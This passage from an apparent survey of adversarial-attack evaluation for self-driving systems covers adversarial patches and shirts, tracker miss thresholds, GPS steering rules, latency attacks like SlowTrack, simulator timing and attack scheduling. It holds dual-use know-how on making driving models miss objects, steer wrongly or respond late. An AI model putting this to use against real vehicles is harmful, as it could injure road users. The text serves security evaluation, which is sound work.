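Braking distance probably explains much of this too. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 metres instead of 20. At that range YOLOv5 detected a clean sign in only a quarter of frames and the patched one in none, so the old patch already worked well at the distance where the car now had to start braking. The patch may not be the only cause, and Wang and colleagues list no gentle-braking runs with a clean sign for comparison.

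Older attacks sometimes succeed in closed-loop simulation too. The researchers also simulated a pedestrian wearing a published adversarial T-shirt, whose pattern hides the wearer from the detector. With the original pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, ranging from none at 25 mph with YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 to all of them at 30 and 35 mph with YOLOv2. The original shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, the distances that matter for braking. The redesigned shirt raised the average collision rate to 82%.

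### How many misses it takes to lose a track

A tracker's effect on an attack depends mainly on its two thresholds. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, call the number of consecutive detections that create a track $H$, and the number of consecutive misses that delete it $R$. If the attack makes the detector miss each frame independently with probability $p$, the chance that it misses a given run of $R$ frames is

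$$p^R.$$

For an attack with a 70% success rate, the probability is $0.7^6$, or about 0.12, when $R=6$, and $0.7^{40}$, or less than one in a million, when $R=40$.

A run of misses can start at many points during the approach to a sign. Over five seconds at 20 frames a second, the probability of at least one run of six misses is 99%, while the probability of a run of forty is about one in 80,000. The same attack on the same detector is therefore either very likely to erase the object or almost certain not to, depending on how many consecutive misses the tracker requires before it deletes a track. Once the track is deleted, the object also tends to stay lost. With $H=4$, the detector has to find the sign in four consecutive frames to start a new track, and at a detection rate of 30% the probability of that in any given four frames is 0.008.

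Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set $R$ to twice the frame rate, or 60 frames for a camera that records 30 frames a second. They conclude that an attack that only hides objects needs a success rate above 98%, which no attack had reached at the time. If misses are independent, a 98% success rate produces 60 misses in a row only about 30% of the time.

All of these figures assume independent misses, whereas real ones probably come in streaks. Suppose the detector still misses 70% of frames overall, but a miss follows a miss 98% of the time. The streaks then average 50 frames, separated by about 21 frames of successful detection. The chance of missing a given run of forty frames becomes

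$$0.7 \times 0.98^{39} \approx 0.32,$$

or about one in three, with no change in the component-level success rate.

Because Wang and colleagues used independent draws, such streaks were very rare in the stop-sign runs. This matters little where the detector found the patched sign in at least 90% of the frames near the braking point, since there were few misses to cluster. It matters more for attacks with moderate success rates at that distance, whose violation rates could be higher in reality.

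A tracker can also prolong an error. Jia and colleagues made the detector report an object slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the displaced detection to the same object and estimates that the object is moving sideways. After the attack stops, the false track can continue for up to $R$ frames, or two seconds at the recommended setting, and the real object must be detected $H$ times before the tracker follows it again. On 20 recorded driving clips, two or three attacked frames were enough on average. Attacking three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. The test was offline, so it measured wrong tracks and not crashes. But it shows that waiting for $R$ misses before dropping a track exposes a car to false positions, even though it protects the car from gaps in detection.

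Large numbers of false detections can also get past a tracker. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) altered images from CARLA so that the detector reported many objects that were not there, then ran the detector's output through four common trackers. With YOLOv3, a score for both finding objects and keeping track of their identities fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, the score under attack was higher, at 25–27%. Another score, which starts at 100% and subtracts all errors as a share of the real objects present, reached −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object. When the attack used a single fixed pattern for all frames, most of the false objects were birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4. A driving system that tracks only vehicles would often filter these out, and the study did not test whether any of the errors changed a car's driving.

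### When the rest of the car overrules the model

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the actual models in the loop, whereas the stop-sign study replaced the detector with its measured miss rates. It attacked three complete agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, without changing their code. Rails predicts steering, throttle and brake directly. NEAT predicts waypoints, which are positions along the intended path, and a controller turns them into commands. TCP uses both methods. The attacker knew the camera model's weights but could only place printed patches in the scene, and could not tamper with the GPS or any other part of the agent.

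Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. Each agent drove up to the patch on a straight road, stopped, and failed to finish the route. For TCP, Wong and colleagues compared this with an empty road, a patch of random noise, and a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting. The car drove on in all three cases. They repeated the test three times and got the same result.

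Steering was much harder to attack. The researchers tried to pull TCP and NEAT into the oncoming lane on a straight road, and to make them miss a right turn. The patches changed the aim angle, the direction the agent computes from the model's waypoints, but hardly changed the steering command. Both agents compare the waypoints with the next GPS target on the route, and steer towards the GPS target if the two directions differ too much.

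To find out how much the rule mattered, Wong and colleagues replaced the model's aim angle with a constant left turn. No patch could have a stronger effect, yet the car stayed in its lane. They then disabled the rules and put the patches back. TCP left its lane, but NEAT still made the right turn, which they attributed to its controller. When they combined the constant left turn with disabled rules, the controller let the command through and the car committed a lane violation. The patch's effect on NEAT was probably so weak or brief that the controller smoothed it away.

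These results come from two locations in one simulated town. The researchers also switched off lighting effects on the patches, which helped the attacker by keeping the colours as designed. But based on the routes alone, Wong and colleagues found that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations.

The rule works because its information comes from a source that the attacker cannot reach. An attacker who could also falsify the GPS might be able to use the rule to steer the car. The rule also applies only to direction, and none of the three agents had a check that overruled an unnecessary stop.

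### When the harm is large

Sahu and colleagues found that cruder attacks did far more damage. They drove Transfuser and Interfuser along one 1,130-metre route in dense traffic and blurred the camera images at different intervals. As in Bench2Drive, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for a collision with a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

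| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser's score fell by more than 99%. The car had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Interfuser covered 9% of the route and averaged five metres from the centre of its lane.

Blur in every frame leaves no clean views to recover from, and it affects all the cameras at once, so comparing cameras would not help much. Transfuser also had an undamaged lidar, but it combines lidar and camera data inside the network, and the controller acts on whatever path comes out. It has no equivalent of TCP's rule, which replaces the model's direction when another source disagrees.

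Because the driving score multiplies penalties, a few incidents remove most of it. Transfuser's score of 18 represents a completed route with three collisions, and its 36 a completed route with two. Very different failures can also produce almost the same score. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.26 without a single recorded infraction because the car got stuck after about three metres, which is far less dangerous than a run with 11 collisions. For this reason, *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports blocked runs separately from off-road driving and route deviations.

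Outside the blur tests, the pattern is irregular. In one set of runs with false objects added to the images, Transfuser scored 23 when the attack hit every frame, 1 when it hit every fourth, and 60 when it hit every eleventh. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of its 18 attacked runs, but only 74 without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what is in view when a disturbance occurs, and note that the simulator has some randomness. Each score appears to come from a single drive, so the differences between the milder attacks might be due to chance, although the collapse under continuous blur is too large and too consistent across both agents for that.

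The attacks generally harmed Interfuser less than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to Interfuser's safety controller, which limits the network's commands. That explanation is plausible, but the agents differ in other ways and nobody ran Interfuser with the controller switched off. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously, with needless stops, that it ran out of time on the benign run.

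An attacker can do more damage by designing the attack in the loop. In *Adv3D*, Sarva, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the shape of the vehicle ahead in 100 highway scenarios reconstructed from real recordings. They kept the shapes within the range of real vehicles and tested two lidar-based driving systems. They ran one search for harmful shapes offline, with the car repeating its recorded path, and another with the driving system controlling the car. They then tested both sets of shapes in closed loop, using jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to measure how rough the ride was.

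| Shape of the vehicle ahead | Detection precision, system A | Jerk (m/s³), system A | Jerk (m/s³), system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 0.331 | 0.315 |
| Optimised offline | 88.3% | 0.337 | 0.424 |
| Optimised in the loop | 80.1% | 0.401 | 0.431 |

For system A, the offline search had almost no effect once the car was free to react, because the shapes it found suited a path that the car no longer followed. Sarva and colleagues conclude that offline attacks do not carry over well to a car that reacts, but the results for system B only partly support this. The offline shapes made its ride nearly as rough as the closed-loop shapes did, even though its perception slightly improved. The closed-loop search also had an advantage because it chose the worst shapes in the same simulations that the researchers later used for scoring. The harm shown is discomfort, as the study reports no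 collision rates.

A smaller experiment on ten of the scenarios more clearly separates the attacks' effects on detection from their effects on the ride. Shapes chosen only to defeat detection cut its precision from 89% to 70% but barely affected the ride, with jerk rising from 0.294 to 0.310. Shapes chosen only to disturb planning left precision at 87% but raised jerk to 0.434. Ranking the two attacks by detection errors would therefore wrongly rate the first as more harmful to the ride.

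The same problem arises with models that write out their reasoning, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which produce a short line of reasoning before a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested these models in closed loop on 50 clips, corrupting their text instructions with typing errors, odd capitals and scrambled words. The corrupted instructions changed the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62% of runs. They changed the car's path in up to 72%, counting only sustained deviation beyond that of the benign run. The two effects were only weakly related. Altered reasoning often left the driving unchanged, and the car sometimes went badly off course even though its reasoning was almost intact. Collisions, which the study measured separately, also increased.

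### What absorbs an error and what amplifies it

Errors that come and go are mostly harmless where a system acts only after several frames give the same result. Automated lane centring has less protection because it steers using every lane estimate. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, Sato and Chen (2022) connected four lane-detection networks to the steering controller of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and attacked them with patches and painted lines on simulated roads. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the lane line on a motorway. Depending on the network and the attack, 43% to 98% of attempts succeeded. Without an attack, the car strayed that far from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of cases.

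Small errors in the same direction add up in the car's position, which helps the attacker. A steady sideways acceleration of only 0.24 metres per second squared, about a fortieth of gravity, moves a car 0.735 metres in 2.5 seconds. A tracker, by contrast, discards small gaps. PolyLaneNet, the network with the lowest accuracy on clean images, was also the hardest to attack, so choosing the most accurate lane detector would not have produced the safest car.

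Prediction modules can make a car react immediately to a distant perception error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, traced how errors pass through driving systems in 121 papers. In one example, an attacker uses a laser to create a false vehicle in lidar data. Modern sensors make it difficult to place the false vehicle within five metres of the car, where it would trigger hard braking directly. A false vehicle further away can have the same effect if it appears to be moving, because the prediction module extends its path until it meets the car's own. This analysis is expert reasoning about how the modules connect, supported by experiments in some cases, so it identifies possible routes to harm but not how often they occur.

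Zhang and colleagues apply a similar condition to combining sensors, where an error in one sensor continues down the pipeline only if it dominates the combined result. That fits the difference between TCP and Transfuser. A second source of information protects the car much more if it can outvote or replace the first than if a network has learned to mix the two.

The harm also depends on which mistake the attacker wants to cause. Driving software brakes when it detects an obstacle, so one convincing fake may be enough to stop the car, while hiding a real obstacle means suppressing the evidence until it is too late to brake. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), researchers falsified the data that cars share about their surroundings and ran the results in CARLA. Making a car appear to be in the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs, cutting the victim's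 speed by about half within a second. Making a stopped car appear to be out of the way delayed braking in 4 of 10. The samples are small, but the difference is in the same direction as in Wong and colleagues' results, where all the stopping attacks worked and the steering attacks did not. Needless braking usually does less harm than late braking, though on a fast road it can cause a rear-end crash.

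A tracker, a GPS rule or a second sensor helps only if it corrects an error before the car passes the last point at which it could stop or turn. Higher speed and weaker brakes move that point further from the hazard, where the sensors are less reliable even without an attack. For a system built from separate modules, the most useful offline figures are therefore the length of the longest streak of errors and where it falls relative to that point. End-to-end agents have no separate track to inspect, and they responded so erratically to an intermittent attack in Sahu and colleagues' tests that only repeated closed-loop runs are likely to show how they will behave.

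## How should simulated time pass while the model computes?

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 1.5 metres while its model spends 100 milliseconds processing an image. A simulated car covers that distance only if the simulation keeps running while the model computes. *Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that most simulation benchmarks for robots pause the environment until the model has answered. In a paused test, this car would respond 1.5 metres earlier than it could on a road, and the test could not detect an attack that only slows the model.

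### A clock that waits for the model

Since version 1.0, CARLA's Leaderboard has paused the simulation while the model computes, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, January 2026). As in Sahu and colleagues' tests, the simulator advances by one time step, usually 0.05 seconds, and then waits for the next command. The command applies to the scene the model has just seen, whether the computation took ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

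Pausing the simulation while the model computes gives the same result on a slow computer as on a fast one, so two laboratories can compare their models' decisions without owning the same hardware. But every model then behaves as if its inference latency were zero.

Bench2Drive inherits this clock, and its scores show the effect. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a driving model that takes about 110 milliseconds per decision and scores 80.30. UniDrive-WM, one of the models it is compared with, takes 2.5 seconds and scores 79.31. At 15 metres per second, a car driven by UniDrive-WM would travel 37.5 metres between seeing a hazard and responding to it, yet the model scores only about one point lower. The latencies come from different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain a more than twentyfold difference in speed.

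Pausing the simulator also hides small overruns. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that issues a new command at every 50-millisecond step in CARLA, which they describe in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*. The model takes 32 milliseconds, but the agent takes 58 in total because the software also formats the sensor data and runs the test harness. In real time, the agent would issue about 17 commands a second instead of 20, but because the simulator paused, it still issued one at every step. When the researchers let the same agent decide only at every second step, it completed 82% of its routes' length instead of 94%, so missed steps can matter.

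### A clock that runs freely

A simulator can also run without waiting for the model, as CARLA does by default. Whenever the model is ready, it takes the newest frame, and its command takes effect on arrival. Hardware-in-the-loop tests usually need to run this way because a real motor or controller does not stop while a neural network computes.

In a pure simulation, letting the simulator keep running while the model computes is less realistic than it looks. Ji and colleagues warn that CARLA's server produces frames at high speed with no shared clock, so frames can get lost or buffers overflow, and a run may crash for reasons unrelated to the driving.

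The simulator's own speed also distorts the delay. Chen and colleagues use the real-time factor,

$$\text{RTF} = \frac{t_{\text{sim}}}{t_{\text{wall}}},$$

the simulated time that passes divided by the time on the wall clock. At a factor of 0.5, a model that computes for 100 milliseconds loses only 50 milliseconds of simulated time. At a factor of 2, it loses 200. A crowded scene can slow down the renderer, which lowers the factor and makes the model look faster just when it has most to react to. If the simulator and the model share a graphics card, they slow each other down as well. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore differ without any attack.

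### A clock that advances by the delay

The remaining method pauses the simulator while the model computes, then moves the world forward by the length of the delay under the old command. This keeps the simulation stable and still penalizes slow models.

Ji and colleagues call their version real-time synchronous simulation. It times the agent at every frame and converts the result into a number of skipped decisions,

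$$n = \max\left(0,\ \text{int}\left(\frac{t_i}{\Delta t}\right) - 1\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the measured latency, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and "int" drops the fraction. If $n$ is above zero, the agent skips $n$ decisions and keeps its previous command for $n+1$ frames. With a latency of 0.13 seconds and a step of 0.05, the division gives 2.6, which becomes 2, and subtracting 1 leaves one skipped decision. The car holds its old command for two frames.

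The rounding favors the model. Any latency below 100 milliseconds gives $n=0$, so a model that takes 99 milliseconds drives exactly as if it took none, and the same would be true of Li and colleagues' 58-millisecond agent. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), a robotics benchmark with the same 50-millisecond step, rounds latency up instead, so 73 milliseconds counts as 100. Neither choice is wrong, but a tester who wants to detect a difference of 40 milliseconds needs a finer time step than either study used.

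The tester can measure the delay at each frame, as above, or choose it in advance. Choosing it makes the run repeatable on any computer and lets the tester raise the delay gradually to find when the system fails. But a constant delay leaves out variation between frames, and Ji and colleagues found signs that this variation matters. UniAD, one of the planners from the collision tests, averaged 2.31 decisions a second on their hardware and scored 30.69 on Bench2Drive with its measured delays. It scored higher, 33.50, at a constant two decisions a second, even though that rate is slower.

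That difference alone is inconclusive because it lies within the usual variation between closed-loop runs. The cause the researchers identified is more persuasive. UniAD has a routine for adjusting its path away from obstacles, which runs only when another module predicts a possible collision, and each call takes more than 150 milliseconds. The planner is therefore slowest when something is in the way. Removing the module that triggers the routine raised the score by 17%, even though the car then had less information about obstacles. A constant delay equal to the average would miss this effect because it would spread the extra computing time evenly over the drive.

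Ji and colleagues also report that TCP, the agent with the GPS rule, lost almost no performance under measured delays. But TCP made 20 decisions a second, and the formula adds no delay at 50 milliseconds per decision, so the test had little chance of showing a loss.

### Measuring the delay

A latency figure depends on where the timer starts and stops. Wang, Yang and colleagues start timing when the camera images begin moving to the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the network, and stop when the planned path is back in main memory. This leaves out the camera's exposure and the transfer of the image to the computer, so the full latency from capture to output would be somewhat longer.

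The first few calls to a network are often slow because the software is still compiling code and reserving memory. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran 20 warm-up calls before timing 200 decisions. On Bench2Drive, the timed decisions took 109.9 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 milliseconds.

GPUs introduce another timing error because the main processor hands them work and continues without waiting for the result. A timer that stops at the handover may record a few milliseconds for a computation that takes a hundred. To avoid this, the program must wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock, as it did for each of the 200 decisions.

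Average latency is a poor measure of jitter, the variation in latency from one frame to the next. Suppose 99 frames take 40 milliseconds each and one takes a full second. The average is 49.6 milliseconds, just inside a 50-millisecond step, but at 15 metres per second the car covers 15 metres during the slow frame. The 95th percentile is 40 milliseconds, so it misses the slow frame too. For systems with deadlines, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) recommends reporting the share of deadlines missed, how late the late results were, and the longest run of consecutive misses. It also warns that timing one input many times measures only the noise of the timer. A tester needs many different inputs, especially to estimate extremes, because the 99th percentile of 200 timings depends on the two or three slowest.

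The same model can be fast or slow depending on the hardware and software beneath it. Wen and colleagues list 99th-percentile latencies for π0.5, a widely used robot model:

| Graphics card | Standard software | Faster runtime |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 131.6 ms | 66.3 ms |
| RTX 4090 | 60.6 ms | 32.8 ms |
| RTX 5090 | 56.8 ms | 27.4 ms |
| H100 | 66.3 ms | 17.9 ms |

Rounded up to whole 50-millisecond steps, these figures range from one to three steps of delay. If the model runs on a remote server, the network adds more delay, which Wen and colleagues put at about 5 milliseconds over fast Wi-Fi and 200 milliseconds for a distant cloud region. A test meant to describe a deployed system should use latencies from the computer it will run on, even if the simulation runs on a larger machine.

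The testbed can also add its own delay. Ji and colleagues' timer covers the agent's entire step function. If the attack injector runs inside that function, its computing time is counted as the victim model's, and an attack that merely takes long to compute will seem to slow the model down. Writing every image to disk can have the same effect. The simplest precaution is to time the injector and logger separately and leave both on in the benign run, with the injector passing the data through unchanged. The measured latency should still include the time taken by a defence that inspects inputs, because that defence would run on the vehicle's computer.

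### How old is the observation behind an action?

Latency is only part of the delay between seeing and acting. Many robots run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a batch of future actions in one call. When the robot executes the last action in the batch, the image it was based on is older than the latency alone would make it. Wen and colleagues measure this as observation staleness, the average age of the observation when the robot executes an action.

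Let $L$ be the latency in control steps and $H$ the number of actions the robot executes from each batch. In synchronous execution, the robot stands still while the model computes. Its first action then starts $L$ steps after the image, the next at $L+1$, and the last at $L+H-1$. The average age is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{sync}} = \frac{H-1}{2} + L.$$

In continuous execution, the robot keeps moving on its previous batch while the model computes, and the model starts a new call as soon as it has finished the last one. When a new batch arrives, its first $L$ actions are already out of date, so the robot skips them and executes the next $L$. Their ages run from $L$ to $2L-1$ steps, with an average of

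$$\bar{s}_{\text{cont}} = \frac{3L-1}{2}.$$

If a robot acts 20 times a second, with a latency of two steps (100 milliseconds) and five actions per cycle, synchronous execution bases its actions on observations that are on average $4/2+2=4$ steps (200 milliseconds) old. Continuous execution reduces this to $5/2=2.5$ steps (125 milliseconds) because the robot switches batches after two actions rather than five. However, the model has to run once every two steps instead of once every seven.

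The synchronous robot also stands still for two of every seven steps. The pauses can be longer in practice. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Urgent Actions Go First*, 2026) measured 500 milliseconds to execute a batch and about 300 to compute the next one in one typical setting, so the robot was idle for more than 30% of each cycle.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of delay by moving the objects in four simulated tasks and injecting delays of 0 to 250 milliseconds. During a synchronous delay, the arm holds its position while the target keeps moving. They extended the time limit by the length of the pauses so that a robot could not fail just because it spent time waiting. Each result is based on 200 attempts.

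When the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced π0.5's success at placing a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even a delay of 200 milliseconds changed success by only a few percentage points, which explains why benchmarks with static objects have not exposed the problem.

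The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres during an extra 200 milliseconds of staleness. Dropping an object into a moving basket tolerates larger errors, because the opening is 12 centimetres wide. The main problem in that task is the pauses, which make the arm fall behind. Wen and colleagues confirmed this with a third mode that has the same staleness as synchronous execution but no pauses. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, this mode raised success on the basket task from 48.5% to 81.5%.

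The researchers also found that delay has roughly the same effect as a faster target. If $S_0(v)$ is the success rate at target speed $v$ without delay, the rate with delay is approximately $S_0(\lambda v)$, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s}-\bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_0$ is the staleness without delay, $I$ is the number of idle steps per cycle, and $a$ and $b$ measure how sensitive the task is to staleness and pauses. For placing the bowl, π0.5 has $a=0.33$ and $b=0.32$. In the example above, staleness doubles from two steps to four and the robot idles for two steps per five actions, which gives $\lambda = 1+0.33+0.32\times0.4 \approx 1.46$. A delay of 100 milliseconds therefore makes the plate about as hard to hit as one moving 46% faster. For π0.5, the formula predicted success at delays not used to fit it, with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points.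 It worked less well for another model, GR00T N1.7, whose success depended heavily on where the target started.

A robot that executes continuously can outperform a synchronous one with no latency. At a latency of one step, its staleness is 50 milliseconds, compared with 100 for a synchronous robot with zero latency and five actions per cycle. With the plate moving at 0.125 metres per second, success rose from 51.5% to 70.0%. The advantage shrinks as latency grows, and in some cases it reversed. With a bowl moving at 0.2 metres per second and a delay of 200 milliseconds, the synchronous robot grasped the bowl in 32.0% of attempts and the continuous one in 27.5%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar reversal in ReflexBench, their six tasks with moving objects, where overlapping computation and movement helped only when the model ran often enough.

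Chen and colleagues also reduced their own model's latency from 125.1 to 65.0 milliseconds without changing its design, and success rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. The increase is smaller than the variation they report between training runs, so it does little to support or undermine their conclusion that latency is particularly important in such tasks. Wen and colleagues' experiments on a real arm are more suggestive, though very small. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres per second, raising the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds cut successful grasps from three in five to none, while grasps of static objects never failed.

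### What delay does to a driving score

SWIFT uses two GPUs to avoid long delays. A large video model on one GPU updates its representation of the surroundings once a second, and each update takes 942 milliseconds. A small network on the other GPU combines the latest completed update with the current camera images to choose a path ten times a second.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then tested how much the remaining delay affects driving. Each decision was based on the observation from the moment it began. CARLA kept running under the previous commands until the delay had passed, then applied the new command. The table gives averages over three runs of Bench2Drive and the distance a car at 15 metres per second covers during each delay.

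| Injected delay | Distance at 15 m/s | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 80.30 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 1.5 m | 75.62 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 7.5 m | 50.24 | 16.7% |
| 1000 ms | 15 m | 11.32 | 0.9% |

SWIFT's actual latency is about 110 milliseconds, so 75.62 describes its performance better than the headline score of 80.30. The one-second result indicates what would happen if the car had to wait for the video model at every decision.

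In Ji and colleagues' tests, UniAD's score fell from 39.53 at twenty decisions a second to 32.85 at one, a loss of about 17%, compared with 86% for SWIFT. But UniAD drove poorly at every decision rate, so its score had less room to fall, and the two studies delayed commands in different ways. Tolerance for delay has to be measured separately for each system.

Delay also makes attacks on perception easier. The car in the stop-sign example had 10 metres to register the sign before it had to brake. At its speed, a delay of 500 milliseconds uses up 6.7 of those metres and leaves about five frames. Since the tracker needs four detections in a row, a single miss in the middle would make the car brake too late. With a delay of one second, the car would overshoot the line even if the detector made no mistakes. A patch that never causes a violation when the clock is paused might cause many on a car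 with ordinary latency.

### Attacks that slow the model down

Some attacks, called latency attacks, delay the model's answer by making the model or the software around it do more work. Driving systems are vulnerable where the amount of work depends on what is in the image. For example, a tracker compares each of the $M$ objects it is following with each of $N$ new detections. This takes about $MN$ comparisons, so many false detections can slow it down a great deal.

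The best-known early demonstration, SlowTrack, altered camera images to produce such a flood. Gu and colleagues report that it slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 454 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. In a simulator running Apollo, the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowPerception had a similar effect using patterns projected into the scene, with an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of simulated runs. Both attacks showed that a late answer could be as dangerous as a wrong one, at least on the systems their creators chose to test.

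Slowdowns measured later were smaller. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots and vehicles, SlowTrack increased tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of 43. Another attack, TrackFlood, slowed the full pipeline by a factor of at most 1.47 with one common tracker when the changes to the image were small, and it caused no missed deadlines at 33 milliseconds per frame. It slowed a pipeline by a factor of 13.5 and made it miss every deadline only when the changes were four times as large. Gu and colleagues also describe an independent re-evaluation of four attacks on the step that removes duplicate detections. The attacks did not transfer between versions of the detector, and on a GPU they could not have caused delays of even 100 milliseconds. The conclusion about delays was calculated from separate timings, not measured by running each attack on each device.

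Gu and colleagues explain the gap between a slow component and a slow system with a simple formula. Suppose a stage normally takes a share $f$ of the total latency $T$, and the attack slows that stage by a factor $A$. If the stages run one after another, the whole system slows by

$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A-1).$$

SlowTrack's averages of 454 and 28 fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. The system misses a deadline $D$ only if

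$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T-1}{f}.$$

With $f=0.06$ and a deadline of twice the normal latency, the attack has to slow the tracker by a factor of almost 18. The deadline might be the interval between camera frames or the fixed cycle of a factory controller.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on the rest of the system. A car that stops when its perception is late will block the road, while one that continues on its last command may hit something. A slowdown can also outlast the attack, because false tracks stay in the tracker's memory. On the Orin, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from about 20 to almost 1,700. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the backlog when the attack ends and the time the system takes to recover.

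A simulator that pauses while the model computes cannot show the effect of an attack that only slows the model. If the attack doubles the computing time but leaves the output unchanged, the simulator waits twice as long and then applies the same command to the same scene, so the attacked run is identical to the benign one. Adding a constant delay also hides the effect, because the delay does not change under attack. The test needs latencies measured frame by frame, or recorded for the attacked inputs on the target computer. The time step must also be short enough to register the added latency. Under Ji and colleagues' rule, an attack that raised latency from 40 to 95 milliseconds would have no effect in the simulation, although a car at 15 metres per second would travel about 80 centimetres further before responding.

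A run with a paused clock is still useful for comparison. SlowTrack delayed the tracker on the Orin and also reduced a standard tracking accuracy score from 57 to 1, so some of the crashes in the original simulation may have been caused by wrong tracks rather than late ones. Running the same attack with a paused clock shows how much harm the wrong outputs cause by themselves. Any further harm in a run with measured delays comes from the lateness, or from lateness and errors together.

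### The attacker's computing time

Some attacks also need time to compute during the run. An attacker can prepare a printed patch or a fixed pattern beforehand, but other attacks calculate a new change for every frame. If the simulator pauses for that calculation, the attacker has unlimited time. The attack can spend ten seconds on an image and still apply the result to that same image, whereas on a road the image would be ten seconds old by then.

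Suppose the attacker's calculation takes 200 milliseconds while the car travels at 15 metres per second. By the time it finishes, the car has moved 3 metres and its camera, running at 20 frames a second, has captured four more frames. The attacker can only apply the result to a later frame, in which the objects have moved and changed size. The attack may still work, but applying the result to the original frame doesn't test whether it does. Few studies report the attacker's computing time. Gu and colleagues name DeepSloth, an attack on networks that stop early on easy inputs, as a rare exception, at about 2 milliseconds per input.

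To test such an attack fairly, the injector should record which frame the attacker saw, wait in simulated time for as long as the calculation takes, and apply the result to the frame that is current by then. This wait delays the attack, but it counts towards the victim's latency only if the attacker's code runs on the victim's computer. The attacker's hardware is part of the threat model because the same calculation might take 200 milliseconds on a laptop and 20 on a rented server, plus the time to send the frame there and back.

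## When should the attack start, and how long should it last?

The same attack can cause a crash or have no effect depending on when the tester switches it on. The rule for switching it on and off is the attack schedule, which sets the start, duration, strength and repetition. If an attack of strength $a$ starts at time $t_s$, lasts $d$ seconds and occurs $n$ times at intervals of $P$ seconds, its strength at time $t$ is

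$$u(t) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } t_s + kP \le t < t_s + kP + d \ \text{ for some } k = 0,\dots,n-1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A patch on a stop sign is active for the whole run. Other attacks take more parameters to specify. For example, *D4+* (2025), a study of hostile driving manoeuvres in CARLA, describes a persistent attack with three parameters and an intermittent one with six.

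The attack window divides a run into phases before, during and after the attack. Before the attack, the system has time to settle and testers can confirm that it is working. *D4+* launches some attacks when the vehicles have reached their target speed and others when they are all at rest, which tests the same manoeuvre in both moving and stationary traffic. Harm can outlast the attack, so testers use the final phase to check whether the system recovers.

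A tester can't measure recovery if the vehicles crash during the attack. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) simulated attacks that delayed the information passing between vehicles by 6, 8 or 9 seconds. In one scenario, where the two attacked vehicles were next to each other, vehicles collided at every delay, which made the performance measures invalid both during and after the attack. Studying recovery in that scenario would require an attack mild enough not to cause a collision.

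### Four ways to choose the moment

| Schedule | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Harm from an attack that never stops | It may not be the worst case, and it leaves no phase before or after |
| Fixed times | Differences between systems, in a form others can repeat | Dangerous moments can fall between the chosen times |
| Random times | Average risk over the chosen range of times | Rare dangerous moments disappear in the average |
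| Trigger tied to the system's state | Harm close to the worst moment | The trigger may miss the worst moment, or use information an attacker would lack |

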